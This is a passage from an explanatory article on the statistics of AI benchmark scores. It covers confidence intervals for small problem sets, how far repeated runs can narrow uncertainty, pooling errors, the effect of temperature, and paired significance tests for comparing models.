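The interval also applies only to problems like those in Tier 4. Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős, a newer set in which models must write formal proofs for open questions posed by Paul Erdős. That is 2.9%, with a Wilson interval of 0.8% to 10.1%. The normal interval, −1.1% to 7.0%, again includes impossible values, this time below zero, and leaves out plausible ones above 7.0%.

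### The rule of three

For scores of exactly 0% or 100%, there is a shortcut that needs no software. Let q be the model's true failure rate. The chance that it gets all n problems right is (1 − q)ⁿ. Now find the failure rate at which a perfect score would have been only 5% likely:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is approximately −q, so

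q ≈ 3/n.

If a model solves all n problems, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is at most about 3/n. The same bound applies to its true accuracy if it solves none of them.

| Perfect score on | Accuracy at least (rule of three) | Wilson lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 15 problems | 80% | 79.6% |
| 30 problems | 90% | 88.6% |
| 244 problems | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| 5,000 problems | 99.94% | 99.92% |

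The Wilson limits are slightly lower because a 95% interval normally leaves 2.5% for error on each side, whereas the rule of three puts the full 5% on one side. Using 2.5% in the rule's derivation gives 3.7/n instead of 3/n.

By the same rule, a model would have to solve about 300 problems without a mistake to support the claim that it is at least 99% accurate. Of the five sets described earlier, only MathOdyssey, with 387 problems, is large enough for that at the sizes researchers usually score. The rule also applies to failures. If a model solves none of 30 very hard problems, its accuracy on such problems could still be as high as 10%.

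### How often the intervals contain the truth

Nobody knows the true accuracy in these examples, so researchers need another way to check which interval is right. They can use a simulation, where they choose the true accuracy and generate scores from it.

Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies at random, with every value between 0% and 100% equally likely. For each one, they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 problems), or 80,000 data sets in total. They calculated every type of interval for every data set and counted how many of each type contained the true accuracy. They repeated this five times with different random numbers, and the results barely changed.

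With 100 problems, the 95% normal intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer problems. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to 95% coverage at every size. The Clopper-Pearson intervals covered the true value at least 95% of the time but were wider than necessary.

Zero-width intervals explain much of this. If every true accuracy is equally likely, then so is every score from 0 to n on a test of n problems. The normal interval has zero width at scores of 0 and n, so it always misses there. Together, those two scores have a probability of 2/(n + 1), which is 50% with 3 problems, 18% with 10, 6.5% with 30 and 2% with 100. The normal interval's coverage with 3 problems therefore can't exceed 50%.

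The normal interval does worse for a strong model than these averages suggest. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 95% and the set has 30 problems. The model will get all 30 right 21% of the time, and the normal interval will then be a single point at 100%, which excludes the true accuracy. In a few other cases, the score is so low that the whole interval lies below 95%. The normal interval therefore contains the true accuracy only 78% of the time, compared with 94% for the Wilson interval.

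The simulation favors the Bayesian interval because it draws the true accuracies from the same flat distribution that the method uses as its prior, which guarantees 95% coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also tried accuracies that clustered around 50%, or at the high or low end. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide on the smallest sets, though this problem soon faded as n grew. Tests with the true accuracy fixed at 50%, 80% or 95% gave much the same results as the main simulation.

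Anglin independently reached the same conclusion by studying sets of 10 to 250 items. With fewer than 50 items and a high true accuracy, the coverage of the normal interval was often below 90% and sometimes 60% or less. Coverage also varied erratically with the number of items, and could be much lower at one sample size than at sizes close to it. The Wilson, Agresti-Coull and Clopper-Pearson intervals all did well.

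*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) reports an extreme case from tests of AI agents that operate a computer. Researchers in that field typically give an agent three attempts at each task, and there are many tasks that the agent nearly always or nearly never completes. The normal interval for the success rate on a single task contained the true rate 25% of the time, while the Wilson interval did so about 95% of the time.

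In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) called the normal interval's coverage "chaotic". They also warned against the textbook rules for when the interval is safe to use, which typically require at least five or ten successes and as many failures. For small samples they recommended the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a slightly different starting assumption.

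### Why resampling does not rescue a small set

Many evaluation tools use the bootstrap instead of a formula. They draw n marks at random from the n marks the model received, with replacement, so some marks repeat and others are left out. They then calculate the score of the new sample. After thousands of repetitions, the range that holds the middle 95% of these scores becomes the interval. The bootstrap doesn't assume that scores follow a bell curve, so people often expect it to be safer on small sets of problems.

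The bootstrap uses only the same n marks. If they are all correct, every resample is all correct too, and the interval has zero width, as the normal interval does. Bowyer and colleagues show this with real results on AIME 2025 II, a 15-problem exam that makes up half of that year's AIME. For some models, both the normal and the bootstrap error bars had zero width. For a model that scored 15 out of 15, the Wilson interval would start at about 80%.

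For right-or-wrong marks, the bootstrap gives nearly the same interval as the normal formula but takes more computation. Each draw is correct with probability s, so the resampled scores have a standard deviation of √(s(1 − s)/n), which is the standard error in the normal formula. Taking more resamples approximates this standard error more closely but doesn't make it a better estimate of the score's uncertainty. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 resamples for every interval, and the coverage was still too low.

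For the 3-of-30 result, the bootstrap interval starts at 0%, even though a model that has solved three problems can't have an accuracy of zero. This happens because a resample has a 0.9³⁰, or 4.2%, chance of missing all three correct answers, which is more than the 2.5% that the interval leaves out at its lower end.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested true success rates from 2% to 98%. Bootstrap intervals contained the true rate about 69% of the time with 15 items and 91% with 100. Arawjo advises strongly against the bootstrap for sets of fewer than 100 items and recommends the Wilson interval for a single right-or-wrong score. Anglin found that the bootstrap can be repaired by adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer before resampling. This works for the same reason that the Wilson interval does, so there is little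 point in resampling for a plain accuracy score. Resampling is useful for more complicated measures that have no simple formula.

Another common adjustment for small samples replaces 1.96 with a slightly larger multiplier from Student's t-distribution, which is 2.045 for 30 problems. This makes the interval about 4% wider, but the interval still has no width when the standard error is zero.

### When is the normal approximation good enough?

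Miller recommends the normal approximation for language-model benchmarks in general and considers the bootstrap unnecessary in ordinary cases. Miller justifies the approximation with the central limit theorem, which requires a large number of questions. Bowyer and colleagues wrote largely in response to advice like Miller's, but they agree that the approximation works with thousands of questions.

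They differ over what to do by default when a set is small. Miller gives no minimum size and illustrates the method with invented scores on three benchmarks, including HumanEval, a programming test with only 164 problems. Bowyer and colleagues also give no exact threshold, because it depends on the circumstances and is hard to know in advance. They argue that none is needed, since the intervals they recommend are just as easy to calculate, do no worse on large sets and do much better on small ones.

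Bowyer and colleagues are right about the plain score of a single model. The Wilson interval takes no extra effort, since SciPy, a standard Python library, includes it. But the difference between the Wilson and normal intervals depends on the score as well as the number of problems, and for scores in the middle of the range it matters less than their title ("Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints") implies. If a model solves 137 of HumanEval's 164 problems, the normal interval is 77.9% to 89.2% and the Wilson interval is 77.1% to 88.4%. They differ by less than a point at each end, which would change hardly any decisions.

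The normal approximation can also be poor on a large set if the model makes very few mistakes. Suppose a model gets 5 of the 5,000 MATH problems wrong. The normal interval for its failure rate is 0.01% to 0.19%, while the Wilson interval is 0.04% to 0.23%, so the normal interval's lower limit is misleading. The smaller of the two counts, right answers or wrong answers, is therefore a better guide than n alone to whether the approximation is adequate. When that count is below 10, the normal interval is a poor choice.

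Miller's approach is more flexible. Its basic formula works for partial credit and for scores averaged over several runs, and it extends to groups of related problems. The Wilson formula in its basic form handles only independent right-or-wrong marks. Bowyer and colleagues offer Bayesian models for related groups, and Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) offer them for repeated runs in *Don't Pass@k*, but these models take more work to set up than a standard error.

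### What does "± 3" mean?

Even a well-chosen error bar is of little use if readers don't know what it shows. Papers and leaderboards often print a score such as 50 ± 3 without explaining the second number. It could be any of several quantities, which can differ by a factor of five.

Take a model that scores 50% on the 272 problems of OCWCourses. To calculate run-to-run error we also need to know how consistent its answers are. Miller uses a convenient example in which the model's chance of solving a problem varies evenly across the set, from 0% for the hardest to 100% for the easiest. On that assumption, the figure after the ± sign could be any of these:

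| Quantity | Points |
|---|---|
| 95% margin, one run | 5.9 |
| Standard error, one run | 3.0 |
| Standard deviation of the score over repeated runs | 2.5 |
| Standard error of the average of five runs, same problems | 1.1 |

The first two rows describe the same uncertainty on different scales. An interval of plus or minus one standard error contains the true score only about 68% of the time, so a reader who mistakes 50 ± 3 for a 95% interval will think the result is twice as precise as it is.

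The last two rows show run-to-run error but not problem-sampling error. A model that always gave the same answers would have a standard deviation of zero over runs, even on a set of 30 problems. In this example, the 95% margin for the average of five runs is about 4 points when the choice of problems is taken into account. Reading "± 1.1" as the 95% margin would understate it by a factor of almost four.

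*Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (Arawjo, 2026) gives several examples of leading organizations publishing ambiguous error bars. Scale AI labels the figures on its leaderboard only as a "range". Epoch AI identifies the bars in its interactive charts as standard errors in just two views of the data. Anthropic described some of its bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", without saying whether they showed a standard error or an interval. Resampling within problems would also keep the set of problems fixed, so those bars probably reflect only run-to-run error. Arawjo found only one report with clearly labelled 95% intervals, from METR, which evaluates AI models.

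Arawjo wants developers to plot 95% intervals, because readers tend to treat any error bar as a near-certain range. Miller suggests printing the standard error in parentheses under each score. Standard errors make further calculations easier, such as comparing two models, and Arawjo agrees that developers should report them too. Near 100%, though, a standard error has the same defect as the normal interval. A perfect score would appear as 100% (0.0%), and a reader who multiplied that standard error by 1.96 to get a 95% margin would get zero.

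The simplest safeguard for a single run is to print the number of problems solved and the total, such as "40 of 41", so that a reader can calculate any of the intervals above. Working out how many problems Astra had missed from "98%" required a news article, a page about the benchmark and some arithmetic.

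## Can repeated runs make up for having few problems?

Repeated runs only partly make up for having few problems. They reduce run-to-run error, and enough of them almost remove it, but they don't reduce problem-sampling error because every run uses the same problems. On a 30-problem set, going from one run to ten typically makes the error bar about 10% to 40% narrower. Increasing the set to 300 problems instead would make it 68% narrower.

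### How the variance splits

Suppose a model works through n problems R times, and its score is the average of all the marks. Let pᵢ be its chance of solving problem i. Some problems are harder for the model than others, so pᵢ varies. Across the target population, it has mean p, the true accuracy, and variance V.

Each answer to problem i is a coin toss with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Call the average of this quantity over the population W. Averaging R independent answers to the same problem divides the coin-toss variance by R but does nothing to V, which comes from the choice of problem. The model's average mark on a randomly drawn problem therefore has variance V + W/R. Averaging over n independent problems divides the whole sum by n:

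variance of the score = (V + W/R)/n.

With one run, this formula gives the same error bar as the earlier one. W is the average of pᵢ minus the average of pᵢ². The average of a squared quantity equals its variance plus the square of its average, so W = p − V − p², which gives V + W = p(1 − p). Separating V from W shows how much of the single-run error bar further runs could remove.

In Miller's example above, the chances pᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their average is 1/2 and the average of their squares is 1/3, so V = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 and W = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. So two thirds of the single-run variance comes from the model's inconsistency, and repeated runs can remove that part. The table applies these values to a set of 30 problems.

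| Runs | Standard error for the same 30 problems (points) | Standard error for similar problems (points) | Problems needed for the same precision with one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 9.1 | 30 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 7.5 | 45 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 6.5 | 60 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 75 |
| 64 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 87 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 5.3 | 90 |

The second column, √(W/(nR)), applies if only these 30 problems matter, and it falls towards zero as runs are added. The third column applies to the target population and never falls below 5.3 points. Most of the possible improvement comes from the first few runs, and even unlimited runs on 30 problems give no more precision than a single run on 90 problems.

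Repeating problems is also an inefficient use of answers. Ten runs on 30 problems take 300 answers and give a standard error of 5.8 points, while one answer to each of 300 problems would give a standard error of 2.9 points. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) explain why this holds in general in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*. For a fixed total number of answers, W/(nR) is the same however we divide them between problems and runs, but V/n shrinks with every extra problem. In their example, which has 400 answers and a V five times as large as W, using 100 problems with four runs each gives a standard error 68% lower than using 10 problems with 40 runs each. If new problems are freely available, it is therefore best to run each problem only once, but an exam with 30 problems limits n to 30.

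All of this concerns plain averages. Wang points out that taking a majority vote over several answers changes a model's expected score, while averaging does not. Pass@k also changes it.

### Twenty runs of nine models

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much scores vary between runs. They tested nine open models, six with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and three with 7 billion. They ran each model 20 times on each of three benchmarks: AIME 2024 (30 problems), AMC 2023 (40 problems) and MATH500 (500 problems selected from MATH). They kept the hardware, software and settings the same and changed only the random seed, a number that determines the software's random choices.

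They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs, and the caption of their figure gives variation of up to 15% on AIME and 13% on AMC. The highest of these values can't be standard deviations if a model's answers are independent. The standard deviation between runs is √(W/n), and W is at most one quarter, so the standard deviation is at most 9.1 points with 30 problems, 7.9 with 40 and 2.2 with 500. The 15 points are more likely the gap between a model's best and worst runs. With a standard deviation of 4 points, the best and worst of 20 runs would typically be about 15 points apart.

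Their later results support this reading. They ran many models ten times each on AIME 2024 and found standard deviations from 0 to 8.9 points, mostly between 3 and 6. Each problem on the exam is worth 3.3 points, so someone who runs a model once could easily report a score two problems too high or too low.

According to Hochlehnert and colleagues, DeepSeek averaged 64 answers per AIME problem for its small reasoning models, while the developers of another model, LIMO, used one. When Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged between one and ten runs on AIME 2024, the averages varied a great deal with one or two runs and much less with ten. They therefore recommend doing at least ten runs on small benchmarks and reporting the mean and standard deviation.

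Ten runs are a sensible minimum for estimating a model's expected score on the 30 problems, because they reduce run-to-run error by a factor of √10, or about three. They don't show how well those problems represent others.

### Two published scores reworked

Their table lists each score as a mean plus or minus a standard deviation over runs. We can turn these figures into a standard error for similar problems. Let s be the mean score and d the standard deviation over runs. Then s(1 − s)/n estimates the single-run variance (V + W)/n, and d² estimates the run-to-run part, W/n. Subtracting d² leaves V/n, and adding back d²/R accounts for the run-to-run error that remains in the average:

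standard error for similar problems = √(s(1 − s)/n − d²(1 − 1/R)).

The table applies this to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its much larger R1.

| | AIME 2024 | OCWCourses |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 30 | 272 |
| Runs | 10 | 3 |
| Mean score | 28.7% | 30.5% |
| Standard deviation over runs (points) | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| Standard error for these problems (points) | 1.5 | 0.6 |
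| Standard error for similar problems (points) | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| The same with one run | 8.3 | 2.8 |
| The same with unlimited runs | 6.7 | 2.6 |

Over ten runs on AIME 2024, the model's average score estimates its expected score on those 30 problems with a standard error of about 1.5 points. As an estimate of its accuracy on similar problems, the same average has a standard error of about 7 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 15% to 42%. The 4.8 in the published "28.7 ± 4.8" is how far a single run typically falls from the mean, so it is too large for the ten-run average on these problems and too small for a conclusion about others.

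On OCWCourses, repetition made almost no difference. Three runs brought the standard error for similar problems down from 2.8 points to 2.7.

The same table offers a rough check. On AIME 2025, another 30 problems from the same contest, the model averaged 22.3% over ten runs, 6.4 points lower than on AIME 2024. If run-to-run error were the only error, a gap that size would be surprising, since the standard error of the difference would be 2.2 points. Allowing for the choice of problems raises it to 9 points, and the gap is then quite ordinary. (If the model had seen some AIME 2024 problems in training, that would also contribute.)

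These calculations assume that the problems are an independent sample and that a model's answers are independent, both within a run and between runs. If some runs went well or badly as a whole, the standard deviation over runs would no longer estimate W/n. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) repeated 120 combinations of model, prompting strategy and task 30 times each, and found that shifts shared by a whole run explained only about 1% of the variation in marks.

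A more practical weakness is that the standard deviation over runs is itself an estimate, and with ten runs it is typically off by about a quarter. The conclusion would still hold with an error that large on AIME 2024, where the estimate was 4.8 points. The standard error for similar problems would be 7.5 points if the true value were 3.6, and 6.0 points if it were 6.0.

A standard deviation estimated from three runs is typically off by about half, and it can be off by much more. In the same column of the table, two models closely related to this one have standard deviations of 0.2 and 2.3 points, but this does not show that the first is ten times as consistent. Combining the standard deviations of this model and the nine related models in the table gives a more stable estimate of about 1.3 points.

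The uncertainty in the deviation has little effect on the standard error for similar problems, which would be 2.3 points even if the true deviation were 2.0. It matters much more for the error on the 272 problems themselves. With three runs, the multiplier from Student's t-distribution is 4.3 instead of 1.96, so the 95% margin is 2.5 points rather than 1.1.

Wang recommends estimating run-to-run error from the marks on individual problems, which is more accurate than using a handful of total scores. This requires the developer to publish, or at least keep, every mark. The estimate of W is the average of p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) over all problems, multiplied by R/(R − 1) to correct for the small number of runs, where p̂ᵢ is the share of runs that solved problem i.

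### The error of pooling runs

A common mistake is to treat every answer as a separate problem. Ten runs on 30 problems produce 300 answers, and using 300 as the sample size in the usual formula gives a standard error of 2.9 points at a score of 50%. In Miller's example, the correct standard error for estimating the score on similar problems is 5.8 points, so the pooled error bar is half as wide as it should be. The pooled bar is too wide for estimating the score on the same 30 problems, where the correct standard error is 2.4 points.

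The formula fails here because ten answers to the same problem share its difficulty and so aren't independent. If a model always gave the same answers, 100 runs on 30 problems would produce 3,000 marks but no more information than the first run.

The size of the mistake depends on the share of single-run variance that comes from differences between problems:

ρ = V/(V + W).

Statisticians call ρ the intraclass correlation. It is 0 if every problem is equally hard for the model and 1 if the model either always or never solves each problem. Pooled intervals are too narrow by a factor of √(1 + (R − 1)ρ) for the model's score on new problems, and too wide by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ) for its score on the fixed set.

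Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both factors on programming problems. They took 100 recent problems from LeetCode, a practice site that tests submitted programs automatically, and dropped one because some answers were missing. Sixteen models attempted each of the remaining 99 problems five times with each of two prompts, producing 15,840 marked programs. The main figures exclude two models that were run under different settings.

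For the typical model, the correct interval for new problems was 2.05 times as wide as the pooled interval, which was itself 1.96 times as wide as the correct interval for the fixed set. These factors are close to the 1.99 and 1.98 that the two formulas above give at the median ρ of 0.74. GPT-4.1, for example, solved 59.6% of the problems, and its pooled 95% interval was 8.6 points wide, compared with 18.2 points for new problems and 4.1 for the fixed set.

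Zhou and colleagues also simulated results for three models with known accuracies. The pooled 95% intervals contained the true accuracy over new problems only 60% to 72% of the time. Intervals that resampled whole problems, keeping the answers to each problem together, contained it about 95% of the time. (The bootstrap works here because the set has 99 problems and the scores are not close to 0% or 100%.)

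Miller warned against pooling in 2024, but researchers still do it. In *Do Repetitions Matter?*, Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025) tested eight models three times on 105 mathematics problems. They report that xAI's Grok-4 scored 79.7%, with a 95% interval of 74.9% to 83.8%. That is the Wilson interval for 315 independent problems. They also found a ρ of at least 0.77 for Grok-4 in most conditions. At 0.77, the interval for similar problems would be roughly 72% to 86%.

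Mustahsan and colleagues give the pooled formula in one part of their paper and the correct split in another. They ran most models 64 times per question. On the easiest level of GAIA, a test of AI agents that use tools, they measured a ρ of 0.77 for GPT-5 with web search. At that ρ and 64 runs per question, a pooled interval for new questions would be about seven times too narrow.

The correct calculation is no harder. Averaging the R marks for each problem gives n numbers, and dividing their standard deviation by √n gives a standard error that includes both kinds of error. V and W don't have to be estimated separately.

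### The limit on what repetition can gain

Unlimited runs remove W and leave V, so they reduce the standard error for similar problems to √ρ times its single-run value. If ρ is 0.74, repetition can narrow the interval by at most 14%. The table's figures for AIME and OCWCourses come from the two reworked scores, and the OCWCourses figure is very rough.

| Test | ρ | Largest possible narrowing |
|---|---|---|
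| Miller's evenly spread example | 0.33 | 42% |
| 99 programming problems, 14 models (Zhou and colleagues) | 0.59 to 0.95 | 2% to 23% |
| 105 mathematics problems, 8 models (Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues) | 0.48 to 0.86 | 7% to 31% |
| AIME 2024, one small model (Hochlehnert and colleagues) | 0.66 | 19% |
| OCWCourses, the same model (Hochlehnert and colleagues) | 0.87 | 7% |
| GAIA, two models (Mustahsan and colleagues) | 0.30 to 0.77 | 12% to 45% |

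Every measured range except GAIA's lies well below Miller's example, so the example makes repetition look more useful than it usually is. Averaging over runs adds information when a model sometimes solves a problem and sometimes fails it, but Zhou and colleagues found few such problems in their raw results. On average, a model solved a problem in all five runs or in none for about 80% of problems.

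Zhou and colleagues' limit of 23% doesn't carry over directly to mathematics, mainly because of the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each next piece of text. At low temperatures, the model nearly always picks the most likely continuation, so its answers vary less between runs. This makes W smaller and leaves less variation for repeated runs to average out. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3 for most models, but researchers usually test mathematical reasoning at higher temperatures. For example, the temperature was 0.6 for DeepSeek's small models and 0.8 for the models in the 20-run experiment. The mix of problems also matters, since W would be larger for a set with more problems of middling difficulty for the model. Zhou and colleagues mention both limitations.

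The closest evidence from mathematics is the study by Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues, who used a temperature of 0.7. Their average ρ of 0.68 implies that repeated runs can narrow the interval by at most about 18%, and their least consistent result implies a limit of 31%. The limit therefore seems somewhat higher in mathematics than in the programming study, but still far too low to make up for a small problem set. Narrowing an interval by 31% has the same effect as roughly doubling the number of problems, for example from 30 to about 63.

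They also report that the standard error fell by only 5% between one run and three, from 2.88 points to 2.73. This figure is hard to reconcile with their other results, and the values of ρ are a better guide to how much repeated runs help. Three runs should reduce run-to-run error by 42%, and with a ρ of 0.68 they should reduce the error for similar problems by about 11%.

Repeated runs also help show how much of the pattern of right and wrong answers comes from the problems and how much from chance in the answers, which a single run can't do. Zhou and colleagues consider this use more important than precision on their benchmark. Two or three runs are enough for a first estimate of V and W, from which one can judge whether more runs are worthwhile. The estimate is crude, because with two runs the 95% interval for the ratio of single-run variance to unlimited-run variance was typically 0.54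 wide, while the ratio itself was around 1.34.

### Why a lower temperature does not help

Setting the temperature to 0 may seem a simpler way to reduce any error caused by random answers. The model should then always choose the most likely continuation and get the same score on every run.

Miller advises against changing the temperature for this purpose and gives an example with true-or-false questions. At temperature 1, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1, as before. At temperature 0, it always gives its more likely answer, so chances above one half become 1 and those below become 0. W falls from 1/6 to zero, but V rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The standard error of a single run stays the same, but repeated runs can no longer reduce it. On 30 problems, the lowest standard error achievable with repeated runs rises from 5.3 points to 9.1.

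Lowering the temperature can also shift the score. If the model's chances of solving each problem at temperature 1 are spread evenly between one third and 1, its accuracy is 67%. At temperature 0 it becomes 75%, because three quarters of the chances are above one half. For real models the shift can go the other way. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy on all three of their mathematics sets, but also more variation between runs.

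In practice, temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical runs. Potamitis and colleagues compared temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7 on some of their tasks. Scores varied between runs about as much at temperature 0 as at 0.7, and in several cases more. They note that commercial services rarely guarantee the same output for the same input.

Fixing the random seed has a similar drawback. It can make a run repeatable, but the score still depends partly on which seed was chosen. Wang also points out that a fixed seed works only for exactly the same model, so it doesn't help when a developer changes the model slightly and tests it again.

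Repeated runs are unnecessary when a model answers a multiple-choice question immediately, without reasoning first, because the software can read off the probability the model gives to the correct option. Miller recommends using this probability as the score for the question, which has the same effect as averaging unlimited runs. This doesn't work when the model reasons at length before answering, as it does on most advanced mathematics problems.

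### What small deviations between runs prove

Researchers often present a small standard deviation over runs as evidence that a result is reliable. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *TGRL*, which proposes a method for training models to reason. Aware that AIME has only 30 problems, they repeated their tests with five random seeds, averaging 16 answers per problem each time. A model with 14 billion parameters scored 64.2 ± 4.1 on AIME 2024 with their method and 57.3 ± 3.8 with GRPO, a standard training method. They call the deviations "uniformly small" and conclude that their improvements are "reproducible and robust to evaluation variance".

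The deviations do show that the result is repeatable on those 30 problems. The average of the five seeds has a standard error of 4.1/√5, or 1.8 points, so another group testing the same model on AIME 2024 should get a similar score. But the deviations contain no information about other problems, because every run used the same ones. On AIME 2025, the same model scored 48.7 ± 3.5, which is 15.5 points lower. If ρ is about 0.66, as it was for the small DeepSeek model, the standard error is about 7 points when the AIME 2024 score is used to estimate performance on similar problems.

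These deviations are also large for averages of 16 answers. If the answers were independent, the standard deviation at a score of 64.2% would be at most about 2.2 points, and with a ρ of 0.66 it would be about 1.3. Five seeds give only a rough estimate, but three of the other AIME results in the same table also have deviations of more than 3 points. Either something besides the sampling of answers changed from seed to seed, or the 16 answers to each problem were not independent. Publishing the standard deviation is useful because readers who know its expected size can spot such discrepancies.

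The deviations give the 6.9-point gap between the two training methods on AIME 2024 a run-to-run standard error of 2.5 points, so the gap is unlikely to come from random variation in the models' answers alone. Whether it would persist on other problems depends on how the two models' results differ from problem to problem. Wang found that repeated runs usually help more with such comparisons than with a single model's score.

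## When is a gap between two models real?

A gap between two scores is good evidence of a difference in ability if it is large compared with its standard error. The standard error depends on how many problems only one of the models solves, so the two scores alone aren't enough to calculate it. On sets of 200 to 400 problems, one run of each model can't reliably detect true gaps smaller than roughly 7 to 13 points.

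### Comparing the totals

Suppose model A solves 150 of the 272 problems in OCWCourses and model B solves 136. Their scores are 55.1% and 50.0%, a gap of 5.1 points. Someone who knows only these totals has to treat the two scores as independent. The variances of independent scores add, so

standard error of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B²).

Each score has a standard error of about 3.0 points, so the gap between them has a standard error of 4.3 points. The gap is only 1.2 standard errors, and its 95% interval runs from −3.2 to 13.5 points.

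Researchers often express the same result as a p-value, the probability that two equally good models would show a gap at least this large in either direction. Here it is about 0.23. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, which means a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors.

This unpaired comparison is the right one if the models took different problems. Wang gives the example of one model that scores 50% on this year's exam and another that scores 60% on last year's. Last year's questions may have been easier. If both models took the same exam, a difference in difficulty could not explain the gap, so the same ten points would be stronger evidence that the second model is better.

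### Comparing problem by problem

A paired comparison matches two models' results on the same problems. Problems that both or neither solve contribute nothing to the gap. Let a be the number of problems that only model A solves, b the number that only model B solves, and n the total number of problems. The gap is (a − b)/n.

On each problem, A's mark minus B's mark is 1, −1 or 0. The average of the squared differences is (a + b)/n, and subtracting the square of the average difference gives the variance. The standard error follows as before:

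paired standard error = √([(a + b)/n − ((a − b)/n)²]/n).

The totals of 150 and 136 fit many combinations of a and b. The table shows two of them.

| | Models disagree on 54 problems | Models disagree on 26 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Both solve | 116 | 130 |
| Only A solves | 34 | 20 |
| Only B solves | 20 | 6 |
| Neither solves | 102 | 116 |
| Gap (points) | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Standard error of the gap (points) | 2.7 | 1.8 |
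| 95% interval (points) | −0.1 to 10.4 | 1.5 to 8.8 |
| Exact p-value | 0.08 | 0.009 |

The p-values come from the sign test, which for right-or-wrong marks is the same as the exact McNemar test. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either of them, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability that a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one. It is 0.9% for a split of 20 to 6 and about 8% for a split of 34 to 20.

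So the same 5.1-point gap is statistically significant if the models disagree on 26 problems, but not if they disagree on 54. The totals alone are consistent with p-values from 0.0001, if A solved everything B did plus 14 more problems, to about 0.4, if the models overlapped as little as possible, with 136 problems solved only by A and 122 only by B.

Checking whether two error bars overlap cannot replace this test. The separate 95% intervals, 49.2% to 61.1% for A and 44.1% to 55.9% for B, overlap by almost seven points even when the models disagree on only 26 problems and the evidence for A is strong.

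Miller gives a version of the paired formula that works from published standard errors, provided that the developer also reports r, the correlation between the two models' marks:

paired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B).

In the table, r is 0.61 with 54 disagreements and 0.81 with 26. If r is zero, the formula becomes the unpaired one. Miller therefore calls pairing a "free" reduction in variance and asks developers to publish the gap, its standard error and the correlation for each pair of models.

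*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) shows how much the correlation matters. It compares the top ten models on a public leaderboard using their results on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with 12,032 questions. The models ranked seventh and eighth differ by 0.91 points, and their marks have a correlation of 0.90. The eighth and ninth differ by almost as much, 0.86 points, but their correlation is 0.75. Detecting a gap of the observed size with 80% probability would take about 4,600 questions for the first pair and about 13,100 for the second, which is more than the benchmark has.

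*DRBENCHER* (2026) reports results on 268 questions, about as many as OCWCourses has, that require a model to look up facts and calculate with them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.1% and Gemini Flash 18.4%, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.243. An unpaired comparison of these percentages would give about 0.6, so pairing strengthened the evidence, but not enough to show a real gap. GPT-5.2 scored 10.6%, and its gap to Claude has a p-value below 0.001.

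The p-values and the percentages in these results may measure slightly different gaps. The tests use a majority vote over three runs to decide whether a model got a question right, but the percentages are probably averages over the runs, because no whole number of questions out of 268 gives 10.6%.

### When the models disagree on only a few problems

Under the sign test, a gap between two models cannot be significant at the 5% level unless one model leads by at least six problems. If the models disagree on five problems and A wins all of them, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625. If they disagree on six and A wins all of them, it is 0.031. A six-problem lead is 20 points on AIME but only 2.2 points on OCWCourses.

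GPT-4.1 nano solved 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and GPT-4o mini solved 3, a gap of almost 17 points. The exact p-value is lowest if nano solved all three of the problems that GPT-4o mini did, and even then it is 0.0625. The gap is therefore not significant at the 5% level, whichever problems each model solved.

Similar limits apply to benchmarks where strong models solve nearly every problem. The four provers that *Pythagoras-Prover* compared on MiniF2F could differ on only 19 of the 244 problems. If two of them disagreed on all 19, one would have to solve at least 15 and the other at most 4 for the gap to be statistically significant, which is a lead of at least 4.5 percentage points.

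Statisticians disagree about whether the exact test is too strict. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) describes exact methods as overly conservative and recommends the mid-p test, a compromise that counts only half the probability of the observed result. For five wins out of five, this halves the p-value from 0.0625 to 0.031. In the example with 34 and 20, it lowers the p-value from 0.08 to about 0.06.

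Kotawala used simulations with 500 questions to measure how much the exact test's strictness reduces its chance of detecting a real gap. The simpler approximate test should have detected the gap 80% of the time. The approximate and mid-p tests typically detected it 79% of the time, and the exact test 76%. All three kept the false-alarm rate within about one percentage point of 5%.

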